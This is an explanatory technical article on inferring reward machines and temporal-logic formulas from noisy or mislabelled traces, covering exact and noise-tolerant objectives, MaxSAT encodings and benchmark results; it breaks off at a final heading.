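# Learning reward machines from noisy and mislabelled traces

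## What is a reward machine, and how do traces come to be mislabelled?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies when a reinforcement learning agent earns reward. Such an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Toro Icarte and co-workers proposed reward machines in 2018 for tasks that consist of several steps in a particular order. Early work assumed that a person supplies the machine. Later methods infer it from traces, which are records of the events in each attempt at the task. The sensors or trained classifiers that produce these records make mistakes, and most of the inference methods have no way to exclude a faulty record. Since about 2021, a small number of papers have tried to recover the correct machine from traces that contain such errors.

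### Reward that depends on history

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the agent's current state and action. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that many practical tasks do not fit this assumption, because the agent earns its reward for a longer course of behaviour.

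The usual illustration is OfficeWorld, a grid map that *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses as its running example. In its common form the grid is twelve squares by nine, and the agent moves up, down, left or right. Some squares contain coffee, mail, an office, or decorations that break if the agent steps on them, and four others are marked A to D. In the Coffee task the agent must fetch coffee and bring it to the office without breaking a decoration. It receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

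In the Coffee task, an agent that steps onto the office square earns 1 if it has already fetched coffee and nothing otherwise. The reward therefore can't be a function of the square and the move alone. All that matters about the past is whether the agent has coffee, so its policy doesn't need to depend on its whole history, which grows without limit. A reward machine stores this kind of summary of the past.

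### The definition, and the machine for the Coffee task

A reward machine works on propositions, which are named high-level events that are true or false at each step, such as "coffee" or "office". The set of propositions reported true at one step is that step's label. The component that turns raw states or sensor readings into labels is the labelling function, or detector. Formally, a reward machine consists of

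- a finite set U of states, among them an initial state, an accepting state (task done) and a rejecting state (task failed for good);
- a finite set P of propositions;
- a state-transition function U × 2^P → U, which takes the current state and the current label to the next state (2^P is the set of all subsets of P, hence of all possible labels);
- a reward-transition function U × U → ℝ, which fixes the reward for moving from one state to another.

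Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) give a smallest machine for the Coffee task in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*. Its four states are u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (coffee in hand), an accepting state and a rejecting state.

| From | Condition on the current label | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee and not office | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and office | accepting | 1 |
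| u₀ | decoration and not coffee | rejecting | 0 |
| u₁ | office | accepting | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration and not office | rejecting | 0 |

If no condition holds, the machine stays in its current state. The conditions for leaving a state are mutually exclusive, so the machine is deterministic: from a given state, a label can lead to only one next state. The accepting and rejecting states have no outgoing transitions.

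An agent starts at column 4, row 6, one square to the right of the coffee. The label there is empty, so the machine stays in u₀. The agent moves left onto the coffee square, where the label is {coffee}, and the machine goes to u₁. The agent then moves right and down, and the machine stays in u₁ because both labels are empty. The agent moves down again onto the office square, where the label is {office}, so the machine enters the accepting state and the agent receives a reward of 1. The trace of this episode is ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩, and the machine's path is u₀, u₀, u₁, u₁, u₁, accepting.

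Once the agent tracks both its position and its machine state, the reward is Markovian again, because being on the office square in u₁ and being there in u₀ are different situations with different rewards. Ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation, then work without changes.

### Outcomes and exact consistency

Every trace has one of three outcomes. A goal trace ends with the task done. A dead-end trace ends with the task failed for good, here because a decoration is broken. An incomplete trace ends with neither, for instance because the agent ran out of steps. A machine classifies a trace correctly if the trace's path through it ends in the accepting state for a goal trace, the rejecting state for a dead-end trace, or any other state for an incomplete trace.

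ISA, the learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, looks for a machine with the fewest states that is correct on every trace it has stored, using ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) introduced JIRP, which has a similar requirement for rewards: given the labels of a stored trace, the machine must output exactly the reward sequence that the agent received. JIRP encodes the question of whether a machine with k states can do this as a logical formula, gives it to a SAT solver (a program that looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula), and raises k from 1 until the solver finds a solution. The question is NP-complete, so the search can be very slow even on clean data. Both learners run alongside the agent and infer a new machine whenever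 a new trace contradicts the current one. The requirement that the machine reproduce every trace is called exact consistency, and noise-tolerant learners replace it with a penalty for each trace left unexplained.

Exact consistency is a sensible rule if the records are right. Xu and colleagues' proof that JIRP converges to an optimal policy also depends on it, because the proof needs the smallest machine that fits every record.

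### Event errors and outcome errors

A trace can contain two kinds of error. In an event error, the detector reports a proposition that was false or fails to report one that was true. In an outcome error, the trace is assigned the wrong outcome, even if its event labels are all correct.

Work on reward machines with noisy labels mostly deals with errors in detecting events and assumes that outcomes are known with certainty. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced PROB-IRM, a noise-tolerant learner for settings where each proposition has its own imperfect sensor, but the agent always knows whether the episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. The journal version, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), defends this assumption for cases in which a supervisor,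 such as a human, can accurately judge whether the task is complete. That seems reasonable for a delivery robot whose customer can confirm the delivery. It is less obviously reasonable when the robot relies on the same unreliable camera both to detect the coffee and to judge whether it was delivered.

Methods based on MaxSAT, a relative of SAT that allows some constraints to fail at a cost, come from a neighbouring field and deal with outcome errors. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, learn formulas of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences such as "reach the goal and touch no wall before then". Their traces come in two classes, positive and negative, and the learned formula may misclassify a few. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), an overview of the method, describes how the noisy test data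 came about: the experimenters switched the class of 5% of the traces and left the events alone. (In that field "label" means the class of a whole trace. Reward machine papers use the word for the events at a single step.)

Both kinds of error affect the result when a learner compares a machine with a trace. Before learning, Parac and colleagues compress each trace, as earlier reward machine learners did, by deleting the empty labels and then any label that is identical to the one before it. The successful run above shrinks to ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩. The following table shows what happens when the correct machine runs on traces of short Coffee task episodes with single event errors.

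| What happened | Detector error | Compressed trace | Recorded outcome | Outcome by the correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | misses coffee | office | goal | incomplete |
| coffee, office | misses office | coffee | goal | incomplete |
| coffee, office | false decoration in between | coffee, decoration, office | goal | dead-end |
| office only | false coffee beforehand | coffee, office | incomplete | goal |
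| coffee, broken decoration | misses decoration | coffee | dead-end | incomplete |
| coffee, mail, office | misses mail | coffee, office | goal | goal |

In five of the six rows, the correct machine's output now differs from the recorded outcome, even though that outcome is correct. The learner cannot tell from the trace whether the error is in the events or the outcome. The record "office, goal" could mean that the agent had coffee but the event was missed, or that it never had coffee and the outcome was recorded wrongly. This is why a method built for outcome errors can also be applied to event errors.

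Sensor errors and mislabelled traces need not occur at the same rate. Suppose every sensor gives the right reading 99% of the time, independently of the others. A five-step episode with OfficeWorld's eight propositions involves 40 readings, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, about 33%. Many of those errors, like the missed mail in the last row, don't put the trace in conflict with the true machine, because the Coffee task depends on only three of the eight propositions. The number of conflicting traces therefore depends on the task and episode length as well as on the sensors.

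### Two traces that no machine can fit

Suppose the detector misses the coffee in the run above. The compressed trace is then ⟨{office}⟩, with outcome goal. In another episode, the agent enters the office without coffee and runs out of time. That trace is also ⟨{office}⟩, this time recorded correctly, with outcome incomplete.

A deterministic machine that starts in u₀ and receives the same labels follows the same path and ends in the same state. That state must be accepting for the goal trace and not accepting for the incomplete trace. One missed detection and one ordinary episode therefore produce a pair of traces that no reward machine of any size is consistent with. ISA's learning task then has no solution. JIRP's formula is unsatisfiable for every k = 1, 2, 3, …, so its search ends only at a time limit.

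Traces can conflict without being identical. Because the machine cannot leave its accepting state, a goal trace also conflicts with any longer trace that begins with the same labels and has a different outcome. For example, if the detector misses the office, ⟨{coffee}⟩ is recorded as a goal trace, which then conflicts with the trace of any agent that picks up coffee, passes the mail and runs out of time.

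In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem with a different cause. Their agent estimates which squares are coffee, office or obstacle, and in their example it wrongly marks a second square as office. On its way to deliver the coffee, the agent crosses the false office and then enters the real one, so it records the label "office" twice in a row but receives the reward only the second time. They conclude that no reward machine over these propositions can encode the true reward, because the labels no longer distinguish the real office from the false one. This error repeats on every visit until the estimate changes, whereas Parać and colleagues model errors that vary from reading to reading.

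### Machines that grow to explain errors

When no two traces contradict each other in this way, a consistent machine always exists, because each distinct beginning of a trace can have its own state. But that machine may rely on differences that are irrelevant to the task. Without compression, for example, the faulty delivery and the idle walk to the office would usually have different numbers of empty steps, and a machine could tell them apart by counting those steps.

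Compression removes that loophole but does not solve the problem. For example, a record might contain five correct traces and a sixth in which the agent passed A, fetched coffee that the detector missed, passed the mail and delivered.

| Compressed trace | Outcome | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | incomplete | yes |
| coffee, office | goal | yes |
| office | incomplete | yes |
| A, office | incomplete | yes |
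| mail, office | incomplete | yes |
| A, mail, office | goal | coffee missed |

Redrawing the four-state machine's transitions cannot make it fit these traces. Visiting A alone must leave it in u₀, because in u₁ a visit to the office would count as success. Getting mail alone must leave it in u₀ for the same reason. But then visiting A and getting mail afterwards also leaves it in u₀, so the machine gets the last trace wrong. Adding a fifth state, "has been to A", fixes this, because mail leads from that state to u₁, just as coffee does. The smallest consistent machine now describes a task in which visiting A and then getting mail can replace getting coffee.

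An agent that follows this machine will eventually try the substitute. It goes to A, then the mail, then the office, and receives no reward. If the detector works this time, the new trace is ⟨{A}, {mail}, {office}⟩, marked incomplete. The record then contains the same label sequence as both complete and incomplete, so no machine can fit every trace.

Gaglione and colleagues also observed this growth in experiments. They ran an exact SAT-based learner of temporal formulas on 148 samples, then on the same samples with 5% noise. Timeouts rose from 36 to 124, and the average size of the returned formulas rose from 3.76 to 5.96 distinct subformulas. The second average probably understates the effect, because the learner tries small formulas first, and the runs that timed out were still moving on to larger ones. Contradictory traces cannot explain the result, because the researchers' problem definition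 excludes any trace labelled both positive and negative. A formula that fits every label therefore always exists, but the size of the one they construct to prove this grows with the square of the number of traces.

For reward machines proper, the evidence on growth comes from noisy rewards. Corazza and colleagues tested JIRP in two environments where the labels were accurate but the size of the reward fluctuated, as when an agent sells ore at changing market prices. JIRP timed out in both, and they attribute the timeout in the ore environment to its attempts to infer larger and larger machines. On versions without noise, it did as well as their own method. Noisy rewards pose the same problem as missed detections for a learner that must reproduce every stored reward exactly.

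JIRP and ISA relearn only when a trace contradicts the current machine, which makes labelling errors more harmful. Once either has found the true machine, correct traces agree with it, so only mislabelled traces trigger new inference, however rare they are among the agent's episodes. JIRP adds each of these traces to its stored set and never removes any.

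## What does a learner aim for once it need not fit every trace?

A learner that must fit every trace takes the smallest machine that does. If it may get some traces wrong, it needs a rule for how many errors to accept in exchange for a smaller machine. Let |M| be the size of a machine M and E(M) the total weight of the traces M gets wrong. Three rules are common.

- **Penalised objective:** minimise |M| + E(M). The weight of a trace is its penalty. ILASP scores its logic programs this way.
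- **Capped objective:** minimise |M| subject to E(M) ≤ κ. The weights add up to 1, so the error budget κ is the largest weighted share of traces that the model may misclassify.
- **Fixed-size objective:** minimise E(M) subject to |M| ≤ s, for a size s chosen in advance.

Actual learners often combine these aims. To find the smallest formula whose error is at most κ, Gaglione and colleagues' algorithm finds the formula with the least error at size 1, then at size 2, and so on, stopping at the first size where that error is at most κ. Their search always ends, but a similar search for a reward machine ends only if κ is large enough to allow for the errors caused by traces that contradict each other.

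PROB-IRM uses the penalised objective but allows at most ten states. Parac and colleagues explain that it cannot add states one at a time, the way ISA does, because ILASP can accept a penalty for leaving a difficult example unexplained. ILASP would then find a solution with a small number of states, and the search would stop too early. They therefore give ILASP ten states every time and let it use fewer.

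### When the three objectives agree

Suppose a record of 100 traces allows the following machines.

| States | Fewest traces misclassified |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 |

A fixed size of four states gives the machine with 18 errors, and so does a cap of κ = 0.18. The penalised objective, in which each error counts as much as λ states, doesn't pick that machine for any value of λ. Four states beat three only when λ is above 1/2, because the fourth state removes two errors, but they beat five only when λ is below 1/14, because the fifth state removes fourteen. The learner picks three states when λ is below 1/8, five when it is between 1/8 and 1, and six when it is above 1.

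If a machine is optimal under the penalised objective, setting κ to its error or s to its size gives an equally good machine under the other two objectives. Any smaller machine with no more errors would have had a better penalised score.

The objectives also behave differently as the number of traces grows. Suppose 10% of recorded outcomes are wrong, so that the true machine misclassifies 10% of traces, and a simpler machine misclassifies 14%. With κ = 0.15, the learner returns the simpler machine no matter how many traces it collects. With κ = 0.05, the true machine never qualifies, and the learner must look for a larger one that also fits some of the errors. A fixed penalty per misclassified trace avoids both problems in the long run, because the simpler machine makes about four more errors per hundred traces, and the penalty for these eventually outweighs its advantage in size.

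PROB-IRM uses penalties but does not have this property. It fixes the sum of all penalties, at 3,200 in the published experiments, so the penalty for each trace shrinks as the number of traces grows. The result therefore depends on the share of errors, as it does with a cap.

### What a penalty assumes about the noise rate

The size of a sensible penalty follows from Bayes' rule under a simple model of the errors. There are two outcomes, goal and incomplete, and each recorded outcome is flipped independently with the same probability η, the noise rate, whatever the trace. The size |M| is the length in bits of the machine's description in some fixed code, and M has prior probability 2^(−|M|), so each extra bit halves the prior.

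If M disagrees with k of n recorded outcomes, the probability of the record given M is η^k (1−η)^(n−k). Multiplying by the prior and taking the negative logarithm gives

|M| + k · log₂((1−η)/η) + n · log₂(1/(1−η)).

The last term is the same for every machine, so the most probable machine is the one that minimises its description length plus the number of errors times log₂((1−η)/η). This is the penalised objective with the penalty determined by η.

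| Noise rate of outcomes | Penalty per error (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 0 |

With three outcomes, where a wrong record is equally likely to show either of the other two, every penalty rises by exactly one bit.

Choosing a penalty for traces the machine doesn't fit amounts to assuming a noise rate η. As η approaches 0, the penalty grows without limit, and in the limit the learner must fit every trace. ILASP accepts infinite penalties for examples that a program must cover. At η = 50%, the outcomes carry no information, so the learner picks the smallest machine regardless of the data.

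Suppose a machine that fits every trace takes 6 more bits to describe than a simpler one that gets a single trace wrong. At 10% noise, the error adds 3.2 bits to the simpler machine's total, so the simpler machine is about seven times as probable. At 1% noise, the error adds 6.6 bits, and the exact machine is more probable, but only by odds of about 3 to 2. The two are equally probable at a noise rate of 1 in 65, or about 1.5%. The number of errors also matters. If the simpler machine got two traces wrong, the exact machine would be more probable even at 10% noise, because the two errors would add 6.3 bits.

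Machines often differ in size by more than 6 bits. In the earlier example of a missed coffee, the learner had to add a state for "has been to A" to fit one faulty trace, which takes at least two more transitions. A simple code specifies each transition by one of three source states, one of four other states to go to, one of eight propositions, and whether that proposition must be true or false. This gives 192 possibilities, or 7.6 bits, so two transitions take about 15 bits. One faulty trace would justify adding them only if fewer than about 1 in 37,000 outcomes were wrong, but three faulty traces with the same pattern would be enough at 1% noise, and five at 10%.

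Learners can measure size in states, literals (a proposition or its negation) or distinct subformulas, none of which is equivalent to a bit. A penalty of 3 therefore means something different in each unit, and a designer who wants it to represent 10% noise has to convert it from bits to the learner's unit first.

### Why event errors break the derivation

The derivation assumes that outcomes flip independently and at a rate that does not depend on the trace. This is reasonable when traces are occasionally mislabelled, but not when a detector makes mistakes within the trace.

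One reason is that longer traces are more likely to contain an error. If the detector makes an error in 1% of steps, about 5% of 5-step traces contain at least one error, but 63% of 100-step traces do (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If every error put its trace in conflict with the true machine, more than half of the 100-step traces would be in conflict. The formula would then give them a negative penalty, so the learner could lower its total penalty by disagreeing with them.

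The true rate of conflict is lower, because many errors, like the missed mail earlier, are harmless. If each error affects one of OfficeWorld's eight propositions at random, at most 31% of 100-step traces are in conflict for the Coffee task, and at most 63% for a task that uses all eight. The right penalty therefore depends on the machine the learner is trying to find.

When rates differ between traces, the same derivation would give each trace its own penalty if the rates were known. At the upper limits for the Coffee task, the penalty would be 5.7 bits for an error on a 5-step trace and 1.1 bits for one on a 100-step trace. The algorithm of Gaglione and colleagues already accepts a separate weight for each trace, although their definition of the basic problem weights all traces equally.

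Event errors also affect goal traces more than incomplete ones. Every required event occurred in a goal trace, and missing any one of them usually puts the trace in conflict. An incomplete trace conflicts only if a false detection completes the task. Parac and colleagues note that the probability of an error-free goal trace falls exponentially with task length. If a detector misses a fifth of the required events, it detects all five events in only 33% of goal traces for a five-event task.

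PROB-IRM sets its penalties from counts rather than log-odds. Each example's penalty is inversely proportional to the number of examples with the same outcome, which corrects for class imbalance, and is multiplied by the number of identical copies. In a simplified case with 100 goal traces and 400 incomplete ones, all different, each class receives half of a total penalty of 3,200, so a goal trace weighs 16 and an incomplete one 4. If these weights were log-odds in bits, they would imply that 1 in 65,537 goal traces is wrong, against 1 in 17 incomplete ones. They were not intended as noise estimates, and ILASP measures length in its own units, but the fourfold difference still means that goal traces are trusted more, even though they are more fragile.

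A simple count of errors also ignores how far a trace is from fitting. In the Coffee task, the trace ⟨{office}⟩ with outcome goal agrees with the true machine if the detector missed only the coffee. The trace ⟨{mail}⟩ with outcome goal agrees only if the detector missed both the coffee and the office. If detectors miss 10% of events, the second explanation is about a tenth as likely as the first, but each trace counts as one error.

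Finally, errors may not be independent, as with the false office in Verginis and colleagues' example. If ten traces had this one fault, a learner would penalize the true machine ten times, as if each trace were separate evidence against it.

### Scoring the next label instead of the outcome

Some learners don't use outcomes to choose a machine. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) extends their 2019 method for environments the agent can only partly see. In one such environment, a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The smallest machine that reproduces this reward needs only one state, because "ate a cookie" is itself a proposition, but that machine does not help the agent remember where the cookie is.

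The learner therefore searches for the machine that best predicts the next label. For each machine state u and current label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that come next in the traces. The learner minimises the sum of log |N(u, σ)| over all steps of all traces, with a fixed maximum number of states. The sum is small if the machine's state rules out most next labels. In the cookie example the best machine has four states: no cookie, cookie in either room, cookie in the green room, and cookie in the blue room.

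This resembles the fixed-size objective, but its loss doesn't count misclassified traces. Each visit to a pair of machine state u and label σ adds log₂ of the number of different labels that ever follow that pair, so a label that follows it even once raises the loss for every visit. Suppose the agent reaches some pair (u, σ) 1,000 times and two labels can follow. The loss is 1,000 × log₂ 2 = 1,000 bits. If the detector reports a third, false label there once, the loss becomes 1,000 × log₂ 3, about 1,585 bits. That one error adds 585 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a misclassified trace at 1% noise. Adding states doesn't increase the loss as long as the machine stays within its maximum size, so the objective strongly favours using a spare state to isolate the error, if earlier labels in that trace make this possible.

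With enough noise, the sets fill up with false labels and the objective can no longer tell machines apart, because it relies on some continuations being impossible. False labels also disrupt the agent while it learns, because whenever a label appears that is not in the current set, the method adds the trace to its record and searches for a new machine, which it adopts only if it scores better on the objective. Toro Icarte and colleagues list detector noise among the limitations they don't know how to handle.

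Most of this sensitivity comes from treating all members of a set as equally likely. If the objective used observed frequencies instead, the same false label would add about 10 bits.

Parać and colleagues hypothesised that erroneous labels make reward machines hard to learn for methods that predict the next label. They placed PROB-IRM among the methods that instead seek a minimal machine that explains the reward. The arithmetic above supports the hypothesis for the set-based objective, but neither PROB-IRM paper tests it, since neither includes a next-label learner among its baselines.

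## How does MaxSAT find an automaton or formula that misclassifies only a few traces?

The capped objective is to find the smallest model that misclassifies at most a weighted share κ of the traces. Trying every machine in turn quickly becomes impractical. If the accepting state cannot be left, a three-state machine with three labels has 729 possible sets of transitions, and a four-state machine with eight labels has about 280 trillion. MaxSAT learners instead encode all machines of a given size as a single logical problem and leave the search to a general-purpose solver.

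### SAT and MaxSAT

A SAT solver works on a formula made of clauses. Each clause joins literals with "or", as in "a or not b", and a solution must satisfy every clause. Neider and Gavran (2018) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables.

If one wrong clause makes a formula unsatisfiable, a SAT solver can only report failure. MaxSAT gives each clause a weight and looks for the assignment that satisfies the greatest total weight. The version that learners use also allows infinite weights, which mark hard constraints that every solution must satisfy. Clauses with finite weights are soft constraints. For example, no assignment satisfies the hard clause "not a or b" together with the soft clauses "a" (weight 5) and "not b" (weight 2). The best assignment makes both variables true, which satisfies "a" and violates "not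 b".

A learner uses hard clauses to ensure that the assignment describes a valid machine, and one soft clause per trace to reward classifying that trace correctly.

### Encoding a machine with n states

Corazza and colleagues spell out an encoding that extends the one in JIRP, and most of it carries over to machines that classify traces by outcome. It needs two kinds of true-or-false variable:

- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if the machine moves from state p to state q on label ℓ;
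- x(λ, q) is true if the machine is in state q after reading λ, where λ is any sequence of labels that begins some trace.

The hard constraints make these variables behave like a machine:

- Before reading anything, the machine is in its initial state.
- For each state p and label ℓ, exactly one d(p, ℓ, q) is true.
- If x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, then x(λℓ, q) is true, where λℓ is λ followed by ℓ.
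- After each λ, the machine is in only one state.
- Every label leads from the accepting state back to itself, and likewise for the rejecting state.

Without the fourth constraint, the solver could place a goal trace in the accepting state as well as in the state where it really ends.

The last constraints encode each trace's outcome. For a goal trace λ, x(λ, accepting) should be true, for a dead-end trace x(λ, rejecting) should be true, and for an incomplete trace both should be false. An exact learner makes these constraints hard as well, while a tolerant learner makes them soft and gives each the weight of its trace. An incomplete trace has two soft clauses, but the machine ends in only one state, so a misclassified trace's weight is counted only once. If the weights add up to 1, the loss is the total weight of the violated clauses, and the learner raises n until the loss is at most κ.

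With n states, L labels and P distinct trace prefixes, the encoding has n²L + nP variables. OfficeWorld's eight propositions allow 256 labels, so a four-state machine has 4,096 transition variables if the learner includes every label, but it can leave out those that never occur in the traces. Long traces also make the problem larger because each step can add a prefix, so it helps to compress them first.

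### Ten Coffee traces with one flipped outcome

Suppose there are no decorations, so the Coffee task needs no rejecting state, and the true machine has three states: u₀, u₁ (the agent has coffee) and accepting. The agent has recorded ten compressed traces. One of them, in which the agent fetched mail and visited the office, is wrongly labelled a success.

| Trace | Recorded outcome | Copies | Weight |
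|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | incomplete | 1 | 0.1 |
| coffee, mail | incomplete | 1 | 0.1 |
| office | incomplete | 1 | 0.1 |
| office, mail, office | incomplete | 2 | 0.2 |
| coffee, office | goal | 2 | 0.2 |
| coffee, mail, office | goal | 2 | 0.2 |
| mail, office | goal (wrong) | 1 | 0.1 |

Identical traces share one soft clause. With three states, the problem has 27 transition variables and 30 variables for the state reached after each of the traces' ten distinct prefixes, counting the empty one. The solver's best results at each size are as follows.

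| States | Fewest traces misclassified | A machine that achieves this |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | pays for picking up coffee |
| 3 | 1 | pays for coffee, then office |
| 4 | 0 | pays at the office, unless the office was the agent's first stop |

With κ = 0.1, the learner stops at three states and returns the correct machine, which misclassifies only the flipped trace. An exact learner continues to four states and returns a machine that gives reward for delivering mail. With κ = 0.3, the search would have stopped at two states.

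No three-state machine fits all ten traces. For the machine to accept "mail, office", mail must lead from u₀ to either u₁ or the accepting state. In both cases, the other traces that don't involve carrying coffee past the mail require office to lead from u₀ to u₁ and mail to lead from u₁ back to u₀. The machine then wrongly rejects "coffee, mail, office", because mail sends it back to u₀. Any three-state machine that fits the flipped trace therefore misclassifies at least two correctly labelled ones.

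If "office, mail, office" had occurred only once, a three-state machine in which mail can replace coffee would also have had a single error, and the solver could have returned it instead of the right machine. No agent picked up coffee twice, so the traces don't determine where a second coffee leads from u₁. Three machines therefore tie for the best score, and the solver may return any of them.

### Learning a formula instead of a machine

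Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences using propositions, the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and operators that refer to later steps. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ means that φ holds now or later, G φ means that φ holds now and at every later step, and φ U ψ means that ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before then.

The Coffee task without decorations is F(coffee and F office), which has size 5 because it has five distinct subformulas. Neider and Gavran devised the exact learner that tries small formulas first. It works on infinite sequences that end in a repeating loop, such as the runs of a program that never stops. Gaglione and colleagues adapted it to finite traces and allowed it to misclassify a few of them.

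Both learners represent a formula as a graph with one node per distinct subformula. The nodes are numbered from 1 to n, every node has a higher number than its children, and node n represents the whole formula. One set of variables records which operator or proposition each node has, and two more sets record its left and right child. Hard constraints ensure that each node has exactly one operator or proposition and that node 1 is a proposition.

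Each trace also has a variable y(i, t) for every node i and step t, which is true if the subformula at node i holds at step t. These are the values of y(i, t) for the Coffee formula on the trace ⟨{coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩, with 1 for true.

| Node | Subformula | Children | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | coffee | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | F office | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
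| 4 | coffee and F office | 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | F(coffee and F office) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Hard constraints link each node's row to the rows of its children. For example, if node i is labelled U and has children j and k, then y(i, t) is true exactly when y(k, t′) is true at some step t′ ≥ t and y(j, s) is true at every step s with t ≤ s < t′. The trace satisfies the formula if the last node is true at step 0, as it is here.

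In the exact learner, y(n, 0) must be true for every positive trace and false for every negative one. Gaglione and colleagues make these constraints soft, give each the weight of its trace, and keep all other constraints hard. They prove that the satisfied soft weight equals 1 minus the weighted loss, so an optimal assignment gives a formula of size n with the lowest possible loss. The search can therefore stop once the satisfied weight is at least 1 − κ. No formula smaller than the one it returns has a loss of at most κ.

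These guarantees apply to the recorded traces, not the true task, as the ten Coffee traces show. No formula with three or fewer subformulas classifies at least nine of them correctly. With four subformulas, "coffee and F office" misclassifies only the flipped trace, which κ = 0.1 allows. But "not office and F office", which is the same size, fits all ten, including the flipped one. The solver minimises the loss at each size, so it returns this formula, which rewards the agent for delivering mail. The search stops there and never reaches the true formula, which has five subformulas.

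The machine learner avoided this mistake on the same data only because "not office and F office" needs four states as a machine, one more than the true task. κ determines when the search stops, but the solver can still fit an error if a formula of the current size does so.

### Trees of small formulas

The logical problem grows quickly with the size of the formula, so both groups also built a faster learner that combines several small formulas in a decision tree. Each inner node tests a formula on the trace, and each leaf classifies the trace as positive or negative.

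Neider and Gavran's version runs the exact learner on small subsets of the examples until the resulting formulas separate every positive example from every negative one. It then gives these formulas to a standard decision-tree algorithm. They tested it on 192 clean samples made from common LTL patterns. With the best settings, no run timed out and runs averaged 21 seconds, whereas the single-formula learner often timed out once a sample's total length passed about 2,000 labels. The formulas that the trees represent were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest ones.

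Gaglione and colleagues build their tree from the top down. At each node, if one class makes up at most κ of the remaining traces, the node becomes a leaf. Otherwise, they use MaxSAT to find the smallest formula whose score reaches a chosen minimum. This formula splits the traces into two groups, and the procedure repeats on each.

Plain accuracy is a bad score for choosing a formula to split the traces. With one positive trace and 99 negative ones, the formula "false" is 99% accurate, but it puts every trace in the same group, so the procedure could repeat forever. Gaglione and colleagues therefore give each class half the total weight, which lowers the score of "false" to 0.5. They prove that any formula scoring above 0.5 splits the traces into two non-empty groups. A formula that gets most traces backwards is just as useful for splitting, so they run the search again with the classes swapped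 and keep the better result.

The finished tree misclassifies at most a share κ of the traces, because each leaf misclassifies at most that share of the traces that reach it. The tree may not be the smallest one that meets this bound. A lower minimum score gives smaller formulas at each node but more nodes.

### What the benchmark shows

Gaglione and colleagues ran their tolerant learners on the same 148 samples, clean and noisy, as the exact learner, which had timed out more often and returned larger formulas on the noisy ones. Each sample contains 12 to 1,000 traces of up to 15 steps, generated from common LTL patterns. Each run was limited to 900 seconds.

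| Learner | Unfinished runs, clean | Unfinished runs, noisy | Average time, clean | Average time, noisy | Average size, clean | Average size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (SAT) | 36 | 124 | 293 s | 781 s | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 130 | 357 s | 801 s | 3.47 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 218 s | 549 s | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 | 212 s | 276 s | 2.59 | 2.54 |

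Not all the columns average over the same runs. Gaglione and colleagues don't say how unfinished runs enter the average time, but the figures make sense only if each counts as 900 seconds, the time limit. Otherwise the 24 noisy runs that the exact learner finished would have averaged 781 seconds each, just short of the limit. On that assumption, those 24 runs took about 163 seconds each, and the 108 runs that finished with κ = 0.1 took about 45 seconds each. The average time therefore mostly reflects how many runs did not finish.

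The size column covers only runs that finished, since the others returned no formula. The exact learner's 5.96 on noisy data comes from 24 samples and the 2.54 for κ = 0.1 comes from 108, so the difference reflects both the tolerance and the different samples. On any single sample, the tolerant learner's formula can't be larger than the exact learner's.

With κ = 0.001, a sample needs 1,000 traces before the learner may misclassify one. That row is in effect the exact problem given to a MaxSAT solver, which left 11 more runs unfinished than the SAT solver on clean data and 6 more on noisy data. Gaglione and colleagues attribute this to SAT solvers being designed for this type of problem. The benefit in the lower rows must come from stopping earlier, since the time grows exponentially with the size the search reaches. They also report that the median run often took as long as the exact learner's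 because both ended at the same size.

The experiment compares only time and size, so it doesn't show how often the tolerant learners recovered the pattern that generated a sample. At most 5% of the traces in a sample have the wrong class, so the pattern always has a loss of 0.05 or less, and κ = 0.05 is enough to accept it. Yet 87 runs at that setting didn't finish, against 40 at κ = 0.1. The looser setting probably helped by accepting formulas that were simpler than the pattern and misclassified more traces. Nine of the twelve patterns have at least five distinct subformulas, whereas the formulas returned at κ = 0.1 average about 2.5. The learners returned such short formulas on clean data too. Some of them may be equivalent to the pattern on the sampled traces.

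Runs that learned trees finished more often than runs that learned single formulas only when the trees grew large. With κ = 0.05 and a minimum score of 0.8, 85 noisy runs didn't finish, almost the same number as for single formulas, and the average tree size was 7.05. Lowering the minimum score to 0.6 reduced the unfinished runs to 38 but raised the average size to 56.55, and trees that large lose most of the readability that makes formulas attractive.

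### Later learners of temporal formulas

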